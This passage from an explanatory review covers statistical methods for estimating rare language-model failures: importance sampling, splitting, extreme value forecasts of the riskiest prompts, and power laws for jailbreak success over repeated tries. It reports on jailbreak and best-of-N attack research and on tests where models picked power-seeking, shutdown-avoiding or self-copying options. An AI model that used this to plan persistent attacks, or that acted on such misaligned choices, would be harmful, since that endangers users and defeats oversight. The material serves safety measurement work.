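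The other two methods extrapolate from the model's internal activations, without needing to find an input that causes the event. Quadratic logit decomposition records the final activations on *n* random inputs and splits off the component of each that lies along a direction leading to the target token. It then pairs every component with every remainder, as if the two were independent, and counts how many of the *n*² combinations (about 4.3 billion for 65,536 inputs) would produce the target. The other, simpler method fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

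Both searches were more accurate than quadratic logit decomposition, while the bell curve was barely more accurate than guessing the same number for every token. Independent-token search did better on the smaller models and random-walk search on the larger ones. Wu and Hilton still want better extrapolation methods because searching is hopeless in some cases, such as a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a chosen hash is infeasible, but treating the output as random gives that hash's probability immediately.

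### Splitting in activation space

The ranking of these methods turns out to depend on how one scores the errors. Wu and Hilton's measure was undefined for an estimate of zero, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates, which a real tester wouldn't know. In July 2026, Parulekar and Liu retested three of the methods on the same benchmark with a loss that stays finite. For a true rate *p* and an estimate *p̂*, it is

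∫ (*t* − *p*) / (*t* + ε)^α d*t*, from *t* = *p* to *t* = *p̂*,

with an extra weight that makes a tenfold error count about equally at five nines and at nine. The small constant ε keeps the loss finite at zero. Setting α to 1.5 penalises overestimates and underestimates about equally, and higher values penalise underestimates more.

For the rarest events, both searches often found no triggering input and so estimated the rate as zero. Quadratic logit decomposition avoided zeros but overestimated the rates, most of all for the rarest events, probably because it treats components as independent when they are only uncorrelated.

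Parulekar and Liu's own method applies splitting to activations. It fits a heavy-tailed distribution to the activations that random inputs produce, then draws a population of activations from it. Each activation has a margin, which is the target token's score minus the highest score of any other token, and the event occurs when the margin reaches zero. The method repeatedly raises a threshold on the margin, discards the activations below it, copies the survivors and moves the copies slightly at random, rejecting moves that fall below the threshold. The estimate is the product of the fractions that survive each stage.

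Splitting had lower squared error in nines than quadratic logit decomposition at all three model sizes. With α at 1.5, splitting had the lowest loss on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied on the two-layer model. With α at 2, quadratic logit decomposition had the lowest loss because it overestimated, and the heavier penalty applies to underestimates. Parulekar and Liu suggest that an auditor of catastrophic risks may prefer the method that overestimates. An auditor could instead add an explicit safety margin to the less biased estimate, so that readers can see how much caution the figure includes.

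None of these estimates is precise for an individual event. The spread of errors across target tokens ranged from 0.6 to 3.1 nines, depending on the method and setting. The reference rates are also noisy at the bottom of the range, because an event with a probability of one in a billion would appear only about four times among the 4.3 billion inputs. Some of the activations that splitting finds may not correspond to any real text. The test models had at most four layers, and nobody has shown that the fitted distribution would describe a large model's activations well enough.

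### Splitting over prompts through a public interface

Subset simulation, which reliability engineers have used since 2001, applies splitting to a system's inputs and doesn't require access to its internals. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used it to find prompts that make models write extremely long or repetitive responses. These failures waste money rather than cause harm, but response length is a convenient way to score them.

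A computer draws 200 random numbers and turns them into a prompt of 40 tokens, using a small open model's numerical representation of its vocabulary. The first stage sends 1,000 such prompts to the target model and keeps the 100 with the longest responses. Small changes to their underlying numbers then give 900 new prompts. A new prompt replaces its predecessor only if its response is at least as long as the current threshold. With a tenth surviving each completed stage, the estimate is

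*p̂* = 0.1^(*m* − 1) · *n*_F / *N*,

where *m* is the number of stages and *n*_F is the number of failures among the *N* prompts in the last one.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the threshold rose from 878 tokens to 1,719, then 8,118, and finally 20,000. The estimated chance of a response that long, based on 3,700 prompts, was 0.034%, or 3.5 nines. Plain sampling with the same number of prompts would find about one such response. For GPT-5.4 at its extra-high reasoning setting, the estimate was 1.3%.

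In four comparisons on other models, the average of five runs fell within the 95% limits from plain sampling. Eshra and colleagues claim accuracy only in the range those comparisons cover. The artificial prompts are a larger problem. When the researchers built the prompts from a different model's vocabulary, one Nemotron model's rate of very long responses fell from 54.5% to 0.93%, a difference of 1.8 nines. The method can compare models on the same artificial prompts, but it doesn't estimate how often real users would see the failure.

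### Sampling the inputs that are likely to fail

Kim and colleagues exploited the clustering of failures in their school mathematics problems. On one problem, 86% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's failures occurred when the ratio of sugar to water ended in 1, because the model unnecessarily converted between cups and teaspoons. On another, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong.

They used the cross-entropy method to learn where the failures were. It starts with all values equally likely, samples some problems, and makes the values that occur in failures more likely. After ten rounds, they mixed the learned distribution with the original one and used the mixture for importance sampling. If 10% of the mixture is the original distribution, no weight can exceed 10, which limits how much a kind of failure that the learned distribution misses can distort the estimate.

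The largest saving was 156-fold, for Gemini on the problem with 35 × 43. But with the same 10% mixture and the largest number of votes per answer, the median saving across 17 combinations of model and problem was about 4.6-fold, and the second largest was 17-fold.

Even when failures are concentrated, targeted sampling may not greatly reduce the number of samples needed. Suppose 80% of failures fall in 1% of the inputs and the other 20% are spread evenly over the rest. The best division of samples between the two regions reduces the number needed by a factor of 3.5, because measuring the scattered failures still takes many samples. If 99% of failures fell in that 1%, the factor would be about 25.

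These results all measure accuracy, and Kim and colleagues name safety guardrails as future work. For the method to save as much on safety failures, the failures would have to cluster on features that a tester can list and vary, such as topic, language or the kind of request. The tester would also have to know how common each combination is in real use. Safety tests also lack the known answers that maths problems have, so a grader's false alarms could lead the method to sample inputs that are wrongly flagged as causing failures.

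Safety failures would also have to cluster without the majority voting that Kim and colleagues used, which removes most random mistakes. On Gemini's best problem, the saving fell from 156-fold with 16 votes to 2.8-fold with eight and 1.1-fold with four. A person who asks a chatbot for something harmful gets a single answer, so the savings for safety failures could be small even if some of the failures are systematic.

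### The methods compared

The rates in this table are the lowest at which researchers compared estimates with a reference value. Most of the tests at one in a billion involved single tokens or chosen words, so they provide little evidence about harmful answers at that rate.

| Method | Source of chance covered | Access needed | Lowest rate checked | Main way of going wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
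| Plain sampling | Inputs, answers or both | Prompts and answers | Limited only by the number of samples | Finds no failures |
| Importance sampling from an altered model | Answers to one prompt | Model weights | About 1 in 10,000 for harmful answers, 1 in a billion for chosen words | Misses a kind of failure that the altered model rarely produces |
| Weighted Ensemble | Answers to one prompt | Ability to continue partial answers, plus internal activations for the best version | About 1 in 80,000 | The score doesn't reveal which partial answers will fail |
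| Input search | Inputs | Model weights and exact input probabilities | About 1 in a billion | Finds no failing input and returns zero |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | Inputs | Internal activations | About 1 in a billion | Overestimates the rarest events |
| Activation-space splitting | Inputs | Internal activations | About 1 in a billion | The fitted distribution is wrong in its tails |
| Subset simulation over prompts | Inputs | Prompts and answers | Within reach of plain sampling, in four comparisons | Artificial prompts differ from real ones |
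| Learned sampling of failure-prone inputs | Inputs, with voting to reduce randomness in answers | Prompts and answers | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 | Failures are too scattered to target |

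## Forecasting the worst prompts in a large deployment from a small test

Splitting and input search try to find actual failures. A developer can also measure how close each test prompt comes to failure and extrapolate to prompts that nobody has sent yet. Suppose a test covers 1,000 prompts and the deployment will bring a million more from the same source. Each of these 1,001,000 prompts is equally likely to be the riskiest, so there is a 99.9% chance that the riskiest one isn't in the test. More realistic test prompts don't solve this. OpenAI simulates deployment with realistic conversations, but Eshra and colleagues point out that these simulations lose precision once a behaviour is rare enough.

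### Extreme value theory

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest or smallest of many observations. Hydrologists use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Its central result, the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, resembles the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent quantities tend towards a bell curve. The maximum of many independent draws, suitably shifted and rescaled, can tend only towards one of three families of distributions. Quantities with a hard ceiling typically lead to the Weibull family, those with very heavy tails to the Fréchet family, and those whose tails thin out roughly exponentially to the Gumbel family.

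The exponential distribution, in which a draw exceeds *t* with probability e^(−*t*), shows how the Gumbel case works. The chance that all of *n* draws stay below ln *n* + *z* is

(1 − e^(−*z*)/*n*)^*n* ≈ exp(−e^(−*z*)).

The right-hand side is the Gumbel distribution, which does not depend on *n*. The maximum is therefore about ln *n* plus a random amount whose distribution is the same at every scale. Multiplying the number of draws by ten raises the maximum by about 2.3 on average, whether the increase is from 100 to 1,000 or from a million to 10 million. This regularity makes it possible to extrapolate from a small sample to a large one.

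### A line through the ten riskiest prompts

Jones and colleagues applied this idea to the per-prompt failure probability *p*(*x*). Probabilities can't exceed 1, so they first convert each one to a score with no ceiling:

ψ = −ln(−ln *p*).

A failure probability of 0.0001 has a score of −2.22, 0.001 has −1.93, and 0.5 has 0.37. Let *S*(ψ) be the survival function, the share of prompts that score above ψ. If the scores follow a Gumbel distribution with location μ and scale β, then

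*S*(ψ) = 1 − exp(−e^(−(ψ − μ)/β)).

Far out in the tail the inner exponential is tiny, and 1 − e^(−ε) ≈ ε for small ε. Taking logarithms gives a straight line with a negative slope *a*:

ln *S*(ψ) ≈ −(ψ − μ)/β = *a*ψ + *b*.

One prompt in *n* scores above the threshold *Q*(*n*), so *S* is 1/*n* there. Setting −ln *n* = *aQ* + *b* and solving gives

*Q*(*n*) = −(ln *n* + *b*) / *a*.

The published paper has ln *n* − *b* in this last formula, which doesn't follow from the line before it. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) has a plus sign instead. The error is probably only in the text, because a line with the wrong sign would not pass near the points it was fitted to.

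To make a forecast, the tester measures *p*(*x*) for each of *m* prompts and keeps the ten highest scores. The estimated survival at the *i*-th highest score is *i*/(*m* + 1). An ordinary regression of ln *S* on the ten scores gives *a* and *b*. The tester then calculates *Q*(*n*) for a deployment of size *n* and converts it back to a probability.

The line has a simple meaning in nines. Since −ln *p* is 2.3 times the number of nines, a straight line in ψ means that each tenfold increase in prompts multiplies the nines of the riskiest prompt by the same factor. Suppose the top 1-in-100 prompt fails with probability 0.0001 and the top 1-in-1,000 prompt with probability 0.001. The nines have fallen from 4 to 3, so the factor is three-quarters:

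| Top prompt in | Nines | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.00 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 3.00 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | 2.1% |
| 1 million | 1.27 | 5.4% |
| 1 billion | 0.53 | 29% |

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the line stays straight over this many orders of magnitude. A bell curve also belongs to the Gumbel family, but its top 1-in-100 and 1-in-1,000 points are 2.33 and 3.09 standard deviations above the mean. A line through them would put the top 1-in-100,000 point at 4.62, when it is actually at 4.26. Jones and colleagues justify the line partly by analogy with training, where the logarithm of a model's loss falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of computing power. They suggest that taking the worst of more and more prompts is also a form of optimisation. The analogy is a reason to try the method, but the case for using it depends on how accurate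 its forecasts are.

### Three measures of deployment risk

They forecast three quantities for a deployment of *n* prompts:

| Measure | Definition | In the example above |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | The highest *p*(*x*) among the *n* prompts | About 2% for 100,000 prompts |
| Behaviour frequency | The share of prompts with *p*(*x*) above a threshold τ | One in 6.6 million for τ = 10% |
| Aggregate risk | 1 − Π(1 − *p*(*x*ᵢ)), the chance of at least one failure if the model answers each prompt once | About 42% for 100,000 prompts, counting only the riskiest 1% |

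Worst-query risk matters most if somebody might find the worst prompt and send it repeatedly. Behaviour frequency counts the prompts that fail routinely. Aggregate risk is closest to what a developer would see in ordinary use, and it can be high even if no prompt is very dangerous. In the example, the riskiest prompt fails about 2% of the time, but many smaller risks add up to 42%. More than half of the expected failures come from the riskiest 0.1% of prompts, which a test of 1,000 prompts would sample about once. To estimate aggregate risk, the method therefore draws failure probabilities for common prompts from the measurements and those for the rarest prompts from the fitted line.

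### Forecasts of harmful instructions

For the main tests, Jones and colleagues had a model generate 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They mostly measured the probability that the tested model would write one fixed sentence containing harmful information. Measuring this takes a single calculation and no sampling. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them, all of which are now old. The test sets had 100 to 1,000 prompts.

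The baseline fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. This is the same as assuming that −ln *p* is log-normal. The errors below are average absolute errors in nines.

| Forecast | Largest deployment | Line through top ten | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 90,000 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 100,000 | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk (from 1,000 prompts) | 500,000 | 1.3 | 2.5 |

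For worst-query risk, 72% of the forecasts from the line were within a factor of ten, or one nine, of the outcome. The share rose to 86% when 900 prompts were used to forecast the risk for 90,000. The average error was 1.7 nines, so if both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than three nines on average. The method was usually accurate but sometimes far off, and a developer with one test set can't tell whether their forecast is one of the bad ones.

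The line underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline, which is an advantage for safety work. The line's average error also fell more with extra data, from 2.0 nines with 100 test prompts to 1.3 with 1,000, while the baseline's fell from 2.4 to 2.3. The line probably improved more because the ten highest of 1,000 scores lie further out in the tail than the ten highest of 100.

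The gap was widest for behaviour frequency, because a moderate error in a rare prompt's score causes a large error in the number of prompts that pass a threshold. These tests used the probability of a single key word because the whole sentence was rarely likely enough to pass thresholds of 10% to 90%. Averaging the forecasts from many random test sets halved the line's error to 0.38 nines, but the baseline's error stayed at 3.5. Much of the line's error therefore came from which prompts happened to be in the test, while nearly all of the baseline's came from assuming the wrong shape.

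The forecasts also helped decide which of two models should generate attack prompts on a fixed budget. Choosing by forecast was correct 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that won more often. It was correct 79% of the time when the true results differed by more than two nines.

### From a fixed sentence to sampled answers

A model can phrase the same harmful information in many ways, so the probability of one hand-written target sentence understates the risk. Angell and colleagues criticise relying on such targets and suggest using their importance-sampling estimates of *p*(*x*) instead.

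Jones and colleagues did run a smaller test without fixed sentences. They sampled 100 (sometimes 500) answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 prompts and counted those that contained the key word. The average error for worst-query risk was 0.17 nines, compared with 0.47 for reusing the highest probability in the test set. In cases where a deployed prompt failed more than half the time but no test prompt did, the forecast exceeded one half 75% of the time. The errors are small partly because the failure probabilities were higher, since a forecast of 20% can't underestimate the risk by more than 0.7 nines.

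Sampling error can make some prompts look riskier than they are. If 1,000 prompts all had a true failure probability of 1%, and the tester sampled 100 answers to each, the highest estimate would typically be 5% or 6% by chance. A line through the ten highest estimates would rise steeply even though the true probabilities were all equal. Sampling fresh answers to the apparent top prompts before fitting the line would remove most of this bias. Jones and colleagues already suggest concentrating samples on the riskiest prompts to save money.

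### Forecasts of misaligned actions

A second set of tests involved no attackers. The researchers generated 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions under each. One answer to each question was a misaligned action, in which the model would seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. A trial was one question under one system prompt, and the failure probability was the chance that the model chose the misaligned action.

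Forecasts of the worst system prompt had an average error of 0.06 nines, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. On questions where no tested system prompt had pushed the probability above one half, the error was 0.19 for the forecasts and 0.28 for the baseline. For the share of system prompts that would push the probability above one half, the errors were 1.05 and 4.10, respectively. When the researchers combined ten questions into one measure, the forecasts and the baseline were about equally accurate. These results show that the method doesn't depend on adversarial prompts. However, a model's choice between two written options is weak evidence about what it would do as an agent.

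### The chance that some prompt exceeds a threshold

A single forecast of the worst prompt leaves out how much the worst prompt varies from one deployment to the next. If *F*(τ) is the share of prompts with a failure probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of *n* independent prompts exceeds τ is

1 − *F*(τ)^*n*.

Angell and colleagues applied this formula to the measured distribution without assuming anything about the tail. They estimated *p*(*x*) for each of the 7,725 rewordings of harmful requests described earlier, then used a random 30% to forecast the other 70%. The forecasts closely matched the outcomes at different thresholds.

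This was an easy check of the forecast. The deployment was little more than twice the size of the test, and each request had 25 rewordings, so nearly every request had rewordings in both. The measured distribution also assigns zero probability to prompts riskier than the worst one tested, and those are the prompts that matter in a much larger deployment.

Combining the formula with the fitted line removes that restriction and shows how to read the line cautiously. By definition, one prompt in *n* exceeds *Q*(*n*), so the worst of *n* prompts exceeds it with probability 1 − (1 − 1/*n*)^*n*, or about 63%. Even a perfect line would therefore underestimate the worst prompt more often than not. To reduce that chance to 5%, the developer can read the line at about 20 times the deployment's size. In the worked example, that raises the figure for 100,000 prompts from 2% to 7%. This margin accounts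 for chance in which prompts the deployment receives, but not for error in the line.

### How much depends on ten points

In the worked example, halving the failure probability of the top 1-in-1,000 prompt from 0.001 to 0.0005 would cut the forecast for 100,000 prompts from 2% to 0.6%. A regression on ten points is steadier than a line through two, but it is still noisy. Schwarzer and Niekum calculated the error that would remain even if the tail were exactly straight. With 44 test prompts and a deployment of 891, the typical error is equivalent to misjudging the size of the deployment by a factor of 25. No method that scales with the ten scores could reduce the mean squared error by more than half.

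Schwarzer and Niekum also found that, on average, the highest test scores lie further out in the tail than the method assumes, which helps make the line climb too fast. With ten points and a deployment 100 times the size of the test, the average forecast on a straight tail equals the highest score to expect from a deployment 4.6 times as large as the actual one. This fits the finding by Jones and colleagues that their forecasts tended to be slightly too high, and more so the further they extrapolated. Schwarzer and Niekum derive corrections that remove the bias exactly for a straight tail. Since the bias provided some safety margin, a developer who uses the corrections should add a margin deliberately.

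### Rare kinds of prompt and real users

The forecast fails more seriously when the test contains none of the riskiest kind of prompt. If one prompt in 10,000 belongs to a distinct and dangerous kind, a test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of including none, while a deployment of a million will include about 100. The fitted line then describes only the ordinary prompts, even if the test data fit it closely.

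Schwarzer and Niekum looked for such errors in real chatbot conversations. They took 85,601 user prompts marked as toxic in the WildChat dataset and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. For all eleven models they tested, the forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At the worst size for each model, the median shortfall ranged from a factor of 5 to 246, or 0.7 to 2.4 nines. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

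Choosing each model's worst size makes these numbers look bad, and 44 prompts is a very small test. The first word of a reply is also a poor measure of harm. Still, the direction of the errors is worrying because it differs from that of Jones and colleagues, whose forecasts were more often too high. One likely reason is that their prompts for each substance came from a single generator, while real users write many unrelated kinds of prompt.

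Even with larger tests, the method's forecasts can be too high or too low. When Schwarzer and Niekum used 5,000 WildChat prompts to forecast 50,000, the average forecast was too high for four of five scores, including the toxicity of prompts and the length of replies. They suspect that some scores level off near a ceiling beyond the range of the test. For the offensive-word score on one small model, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts and too high with 25,000.

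### Larger deployments and changing traffic

Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts on deployments up to about 1,000 times larger than the small test they forecast from. Forecasting from 1,000 prompts to a billion means extrapolating by a factor of a million. They argue that this takes only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot, but a tail that is straight over the first factor of 1,000 may bend over the next, and rare kinds of prompt become more likely to appear with each tenfold increase in deployment size.

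They also drew test and deployment prompts from the same source. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that a very small difference between the two can ruin a forecast. If two prompts in a million come from a far riskier source, the usual measures of difference between distributions stay near zero, but the top 1-in-a-million prompt can be arbitrarily worse. In an experiment where a model had to keep a password secret, they drew test prompts only from the mildest family of attempts and deployment prompts from the others. The typical error in forecasting the worst leak rose from about 1.8 nines to 3.7.

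A developer can allow for a limited shift. If prompts at every high level of risk are at most ten times as common in deployment as in the test, the developer can cover the difference by reading the line at ten times the deployment size. In the worked example, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would rise from 2% to 5%. The factor of ten is hard to justify, especially when attackers change their prompts in response to the model's refusals, a case that Jones and colleagues leave out. They suggest refitting the line to live traffic, which would let a developer track gradual changes and estimate how much longer a deployment can continue at low risk.

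### Training a model so that forecasts work

No forecasting method can infer the risk of a rare, dangerous kind of prompt from common prompts that carry no information about it. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model. During fine-tuning, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, forecast the deployment's risk from the test set, and adjust the model to reduce the error. They block the part of each adjustment that would raise a prompt's risk, so that forecasts can't improve by making the model more dangerous.

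In the password experiment, on a model with 0.6 billion parameters, this method cut the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. Training only to minimise leaks cut it by a factor of less than 6. Both methods made leaks far less likely. On the toxic WildChat prompts, the first attempts left the models answering ordinary questions mostly with asterisks. A gentler version kept nearly all replies normal and cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2, so the typical error was a little over half its original size.

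The method needs risk scores for a deployment-sized set of prompts during training, so it is most useful to a developer who will later make many forecasts from small tests. It could also lower a model's score without making the model safer, for instance if the model learns to leak the password later in the reply. In 8,064 sampled replies from a larger version of the model, the researchers found no leaks of any kind after training, compared with 388 before.

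## Repeated attempts and attackers who adapt

Forecasters can assume that each prompt in ordinary traffic arrives once, but an attacker can send the same harmful request a thousand times and needs only one success. Attack success rates therefore rise with the number of tries. How fast they rise depends on how much the failure probability varies between requests.

### One try and a hundred tries

Suppose a model fails 1% of the time on every harmful request in a test. If tries are independent, an attacker with 100 tries per request will get at least one harmful answer to 1 − 0.99^100 = 63% of the requests. Now suppose the model fails 2% of the time on half of the requests and never on the other half. The average failure rate on a single try is still 1%, but the attacker will get a harmful answer to only ½ × (1 − 0.98^100) = 43% of the requests, and to no more than half even with unlimited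 tries.

If *p* is the failure probability of a randomly chosen request, the attack success rate after *N* tries is

ASR(*N*) = 1 − E[(1 − *p*)^*N*],

where E is the average over requests. For a given one-try rate, this is highest when all requests are equally risky, and any spread lowers it. It is lowest when some requests always work and the rest never do, because further tries then add nothing. With a one-try rate of *p̄*,

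*p̄* ≤ ASR(*N*) ≤ 1 − (1 − *p̄*)^*N*.

If the chance of failure on one try is 1%, the chance of at least one failure in 100 tries can therefore be anywhere from 1% to 63%, or from 2.0 nines to 0.2. Tao's rule of thumb, that *N* tries reduce reliability by log₁₀ *N* nines, gives the worst case.

In practice, the chance that an attempt succeeds can vary widely between attack goals. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's results for attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 while it operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards. Attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. If every goal had the same 17.8% chance per attempt, attackers would have achieved practically all of them within 200 attempts, but they failed at about a fifth.

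### How a spread of probabilities produces a power law

A convenient way to describe the spread is a beta distribution, whose density is proportional to *p*^(α − 1) · (1 − *p*)^(β − 1). Multiplying this by (1 − *p*)^*N* gives the same expression with β + *N* in place of β, so the average has an exact solution. The share of requests still unbroken after *N* tries is

E[(1 − *p*)^*N*] = Γ(α + β) Γ(β + *N*) / [Γ(β) Γ(α + β + *N*)] ≈ *C* · *N*^(−α),

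where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions, and *C* = Γ(α + β)/Γ(β). This is a power law. Each tenfold increase in tries divides the unbroken share by 10^α, which is about 2.5 if α is 0.4.

The exponent depends only on the most resistant requests. After *N* tries, an attacker has probably succeeded on the requests with failure probabilities well above 1/*N* but on few of those well below it. If failure probabilities follow a beta distribution, the share of requests with probabilities below 1/*N* shrinks in proportion to *N*^(−α).

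Researchers found such power laws in 2024, before they had this explanation. Brown and colleagues reported one for language models that made repeated attempts at mathematics and coding problems, and Hughes and colleagues reported one for automated jailbreaks. Both groups fitted

−ln ASR(*N*) ≈ *a* · *N*^(−*b*).

When the success rate is near 100%, −ln ASR is almost equal to the unbroken share, so this is the same law.

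The result was puzzling because the chance that a single request survives *N* tries is (1 − *p*)^*N*, which falls exponentially. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) confirmed that each request in the 2024 data followed an exponential. They also proved that the average across requests follows a power law with exponent *b* if the density of *p* across requests behaves like *p*^(*b* − 1) near zero. With mild extra conditions, the converse also holds. Their account also explains why the average survival rate for Llama 3 8B fell faster than any power law. The attackers broke the model on all 159 requests within their budget, so it had no tail of very resistant requests.

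### The crossover to exponential decay

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, reported that a strong attack can change the form of the curve. Their model has one additional parameter. Let *p*₀ be the lowest failure probability that any request approaches, and let μ = −ln(1 − *p*₀). If the share of requests near that minimum follows a power law with exponent ν, then for large *N* the unbroken share is about

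*C* · *N*^(−ν) · e^(−μ*N*).

Without an attack, some requests are almost perfectly safe, so μ is zero and only the power law remains. A strong attack gives even the safest request some chance of failure, and the exponential factor dominates after about ν/μ tries. Halder and colleagues derive a similar change from a physics-inspired model of text generation, in which the attack shifts probability towards regions of unsafe answers.

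A worked example shows how late the change can appear. The middle column uses a beta distribution with α = 0.4 and β = 4, which has a failure rate of 9.1% on one try. The last column adds an independent 0.1% chance of failure on each try for every request.

| Tries | Unbroken if all requests are equally risky | Unbroken with the beta distribution | Unbroken with the extra 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
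| 1 | 91% | 91% | 91% |
| 10 | 39% | 59% | 59% |
| 100 | 0.007% | 26% | 24% |
| 1,000 | Practically none | 11% | 3.9% |
| 10,000 | Practically none | 4.2% | 0.0002% |

After 100 tries, the last two columns differ by less than the sampling error of a test with 159 requests (about 3.5 percentage points), but after 10,000 tries they differ by a factor of more than 20,000.

To find the form in real data, Halder and colleagues plotted ln(−ln ASR) against ln *N*, which gives a straight line for a power law and a line that bends downwards if μ is above zero. They used Llama and OLMo models with and without attacks, and Mistral-7B as the grader. These are the forms that different groups have reported:

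| Model and condition | Reported form | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Several leading models of 2024, automated jailbreaks | Power law | Hughes and colleagues |
| Llama 3 8B, same jailbreaks | Faster than a power law | Hughes and colleagues |
| Llama and OLMo models, no attack | Power law | Halder and colleagues |
| Llama-3.2-3B, strong attack | Power law, then exponential | Halder and colleagues |
| "GPT-Turbo-4.5", strong attack | Close to a power law | Halder and colleagues |

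Biroli (2026) disputes both forms in *Escaping Alignment*. In his data from small open models, the local exponent (the steepness of the curve at a given number of tries) rose from about 0.1 at two tries to above 2 at several hundred, and never settled at a fixed value. He explains this with a model in which the logarithm of the failure probability roughly follows a bell curve across requests. This distribution has fewer extremely resistant requests than a beta distribution, so the exponent keeps rising slowly with the logarithm of *N*.

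He attributes the exponential part to the size of the test set. For a set of *P* requests, the unbroken share is an average of *P* exponentials, one per request. Once an attacker has broken nearly all of them, the average depends almost entirely on the hardest request, which each try breaks with probability *p*₀. The unbroken share after *N* tries is then about (1 − *p*₀)^*N* / *P*, which is exponential however difficulty varies in the wider population. As this explanation predicts, the curves for smaller random subsets of his 400 requests became exponential after fewer tries.

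That is good evidence about his own data but weaker evidence against Halder and colleagues, because Biroli says his model doesn't describe attacks that improve step by step, including the kind they used. The two accounts agree on the mathematics but differ on whether the safest request in a much larger set would still have a failure probability clearly above zero. For a defender with a fixed list of catastrophic requests, the curve ends in an exponential under both accounts.

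### Predicting thousands of tries from a hundred

The obvious way to forecast is to measure each request's success rate in a small test and put it into the formula for ASR(*N*). This treats every request that never failed in the test as unbreakable. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, fit a beta distribution to the counts instead, then extrapolate from the success rate they observed after *n* tries:

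ASR(*N*) ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR(*n*)) · (*n*/*N*)^α.

If 100 tries broke 70% of requests and α is 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 tries is 1 − 0.30 × 0.40 = 88%.

They tested 12 combinations of attack, model and grader on 159 requests. The beta forecast used 100 tries per request to predict the success rate after 1,000 tries. Its average error was 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12.0 for the obvious method, and its largest error was about 6 points. In one case the true rate was 92.6%, the beta forecast was 89.4% and the obvious method gave 77.2%. With only 40 requests, the beta forecast's average error rose to 2.9 points.

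The number of tries needed to break 95% of requests was harder to predict. From 200 tries, Feng and colleagues predicted 466, 382 and 197, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. These forecasts are useful, but the longest extrapolates by a factor of only 2.4.

Biroli extrapolated further, from 100 tries to 10,000, on two Qwen models. His forecasts of the unbroken share were off by a factor of about 1.2 (0.09 on a base-10 logarithmic scale), while a beta fit was off by factors of 1.7 and 2.0. On the smaller model, the two methods were equally accurate up to about 300 tries. He used only 400 requests, so an unbroken share below 0.25% is less than one request, and the comparison at the highest numbers of tries depends on a few prompts.

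Fitting the distribution of failure probabilities is more efficient than fitting a line to the success curve. Schaeffer and colleagues found that it reduced the relative error in the exponent about tenfold on synthetic data. Their method uses the number of requests with no successful attempts as evidence about the tail, but doesn't assume that those requests are impossible to break.

A curve fitted to test results can't reveal failure probabilities too low for the test to detect. After 100 tries without a failure, a request with a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 looks the same as one with a probability of zero, but 100,000 tries will almost certainly break it. For Claude Opus 4.6, a power law through the rates at one and 200 tries has an exponent of about 0.25 and would leave 8% of the goals unbroken after 10,000 tries. If the goals still unbroken after 200 tries were unbreakable, 21%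 would remain. Both curves fit the published rates. A forecast to ten times as many tries as were tested has reasonable support, but one to a thousand times as many depends mostly on what is assumed about requests with very low failure probabilities.

All these curves also assume that the attacker chooses each attempt afresh and learns nothing from earlier ones. An attacker who does learn can succeed much more often than the curves predict.

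### Why attack success rates are seldom comparable

The AI security company Gray Swan publishes results for many models under the same conditions. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how well safeguards hold against jailbreaks that seek help with chemical or biological weapons, and reports the "chance of a break within one attempt". In November 2026 it listed these figures:

| Model | Chemical | Biological |
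|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% (1.9 nines) | 2.9% (1.5 nines) |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% (1.6 nines) | 3.3% (1.5 nines) |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% (1.2 nines) | 6.2% (1.2 nines) |

The label is precise enough to show readers that the number is not the risk from a persistent attacker. Under the limits given earlier, a model with a one-try rate of 1.4% could have a rate anywhere from 1.4% to 76% after 100 tries, and a model with a one-try rate of 5.7% could have a rate anywhere from 5.7% to 99.7%. The model with the lower one-try rate could therefore be easier to break with 100 tries.

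Such reversals do happen between attacks. Feng and colleagues found that one automated attack on GPT-4.1-mini succeeded less often than another when given one try, but more often when given 15. After 1,000 tries, it had succeeded on 93% of the requests and the other on 75%.

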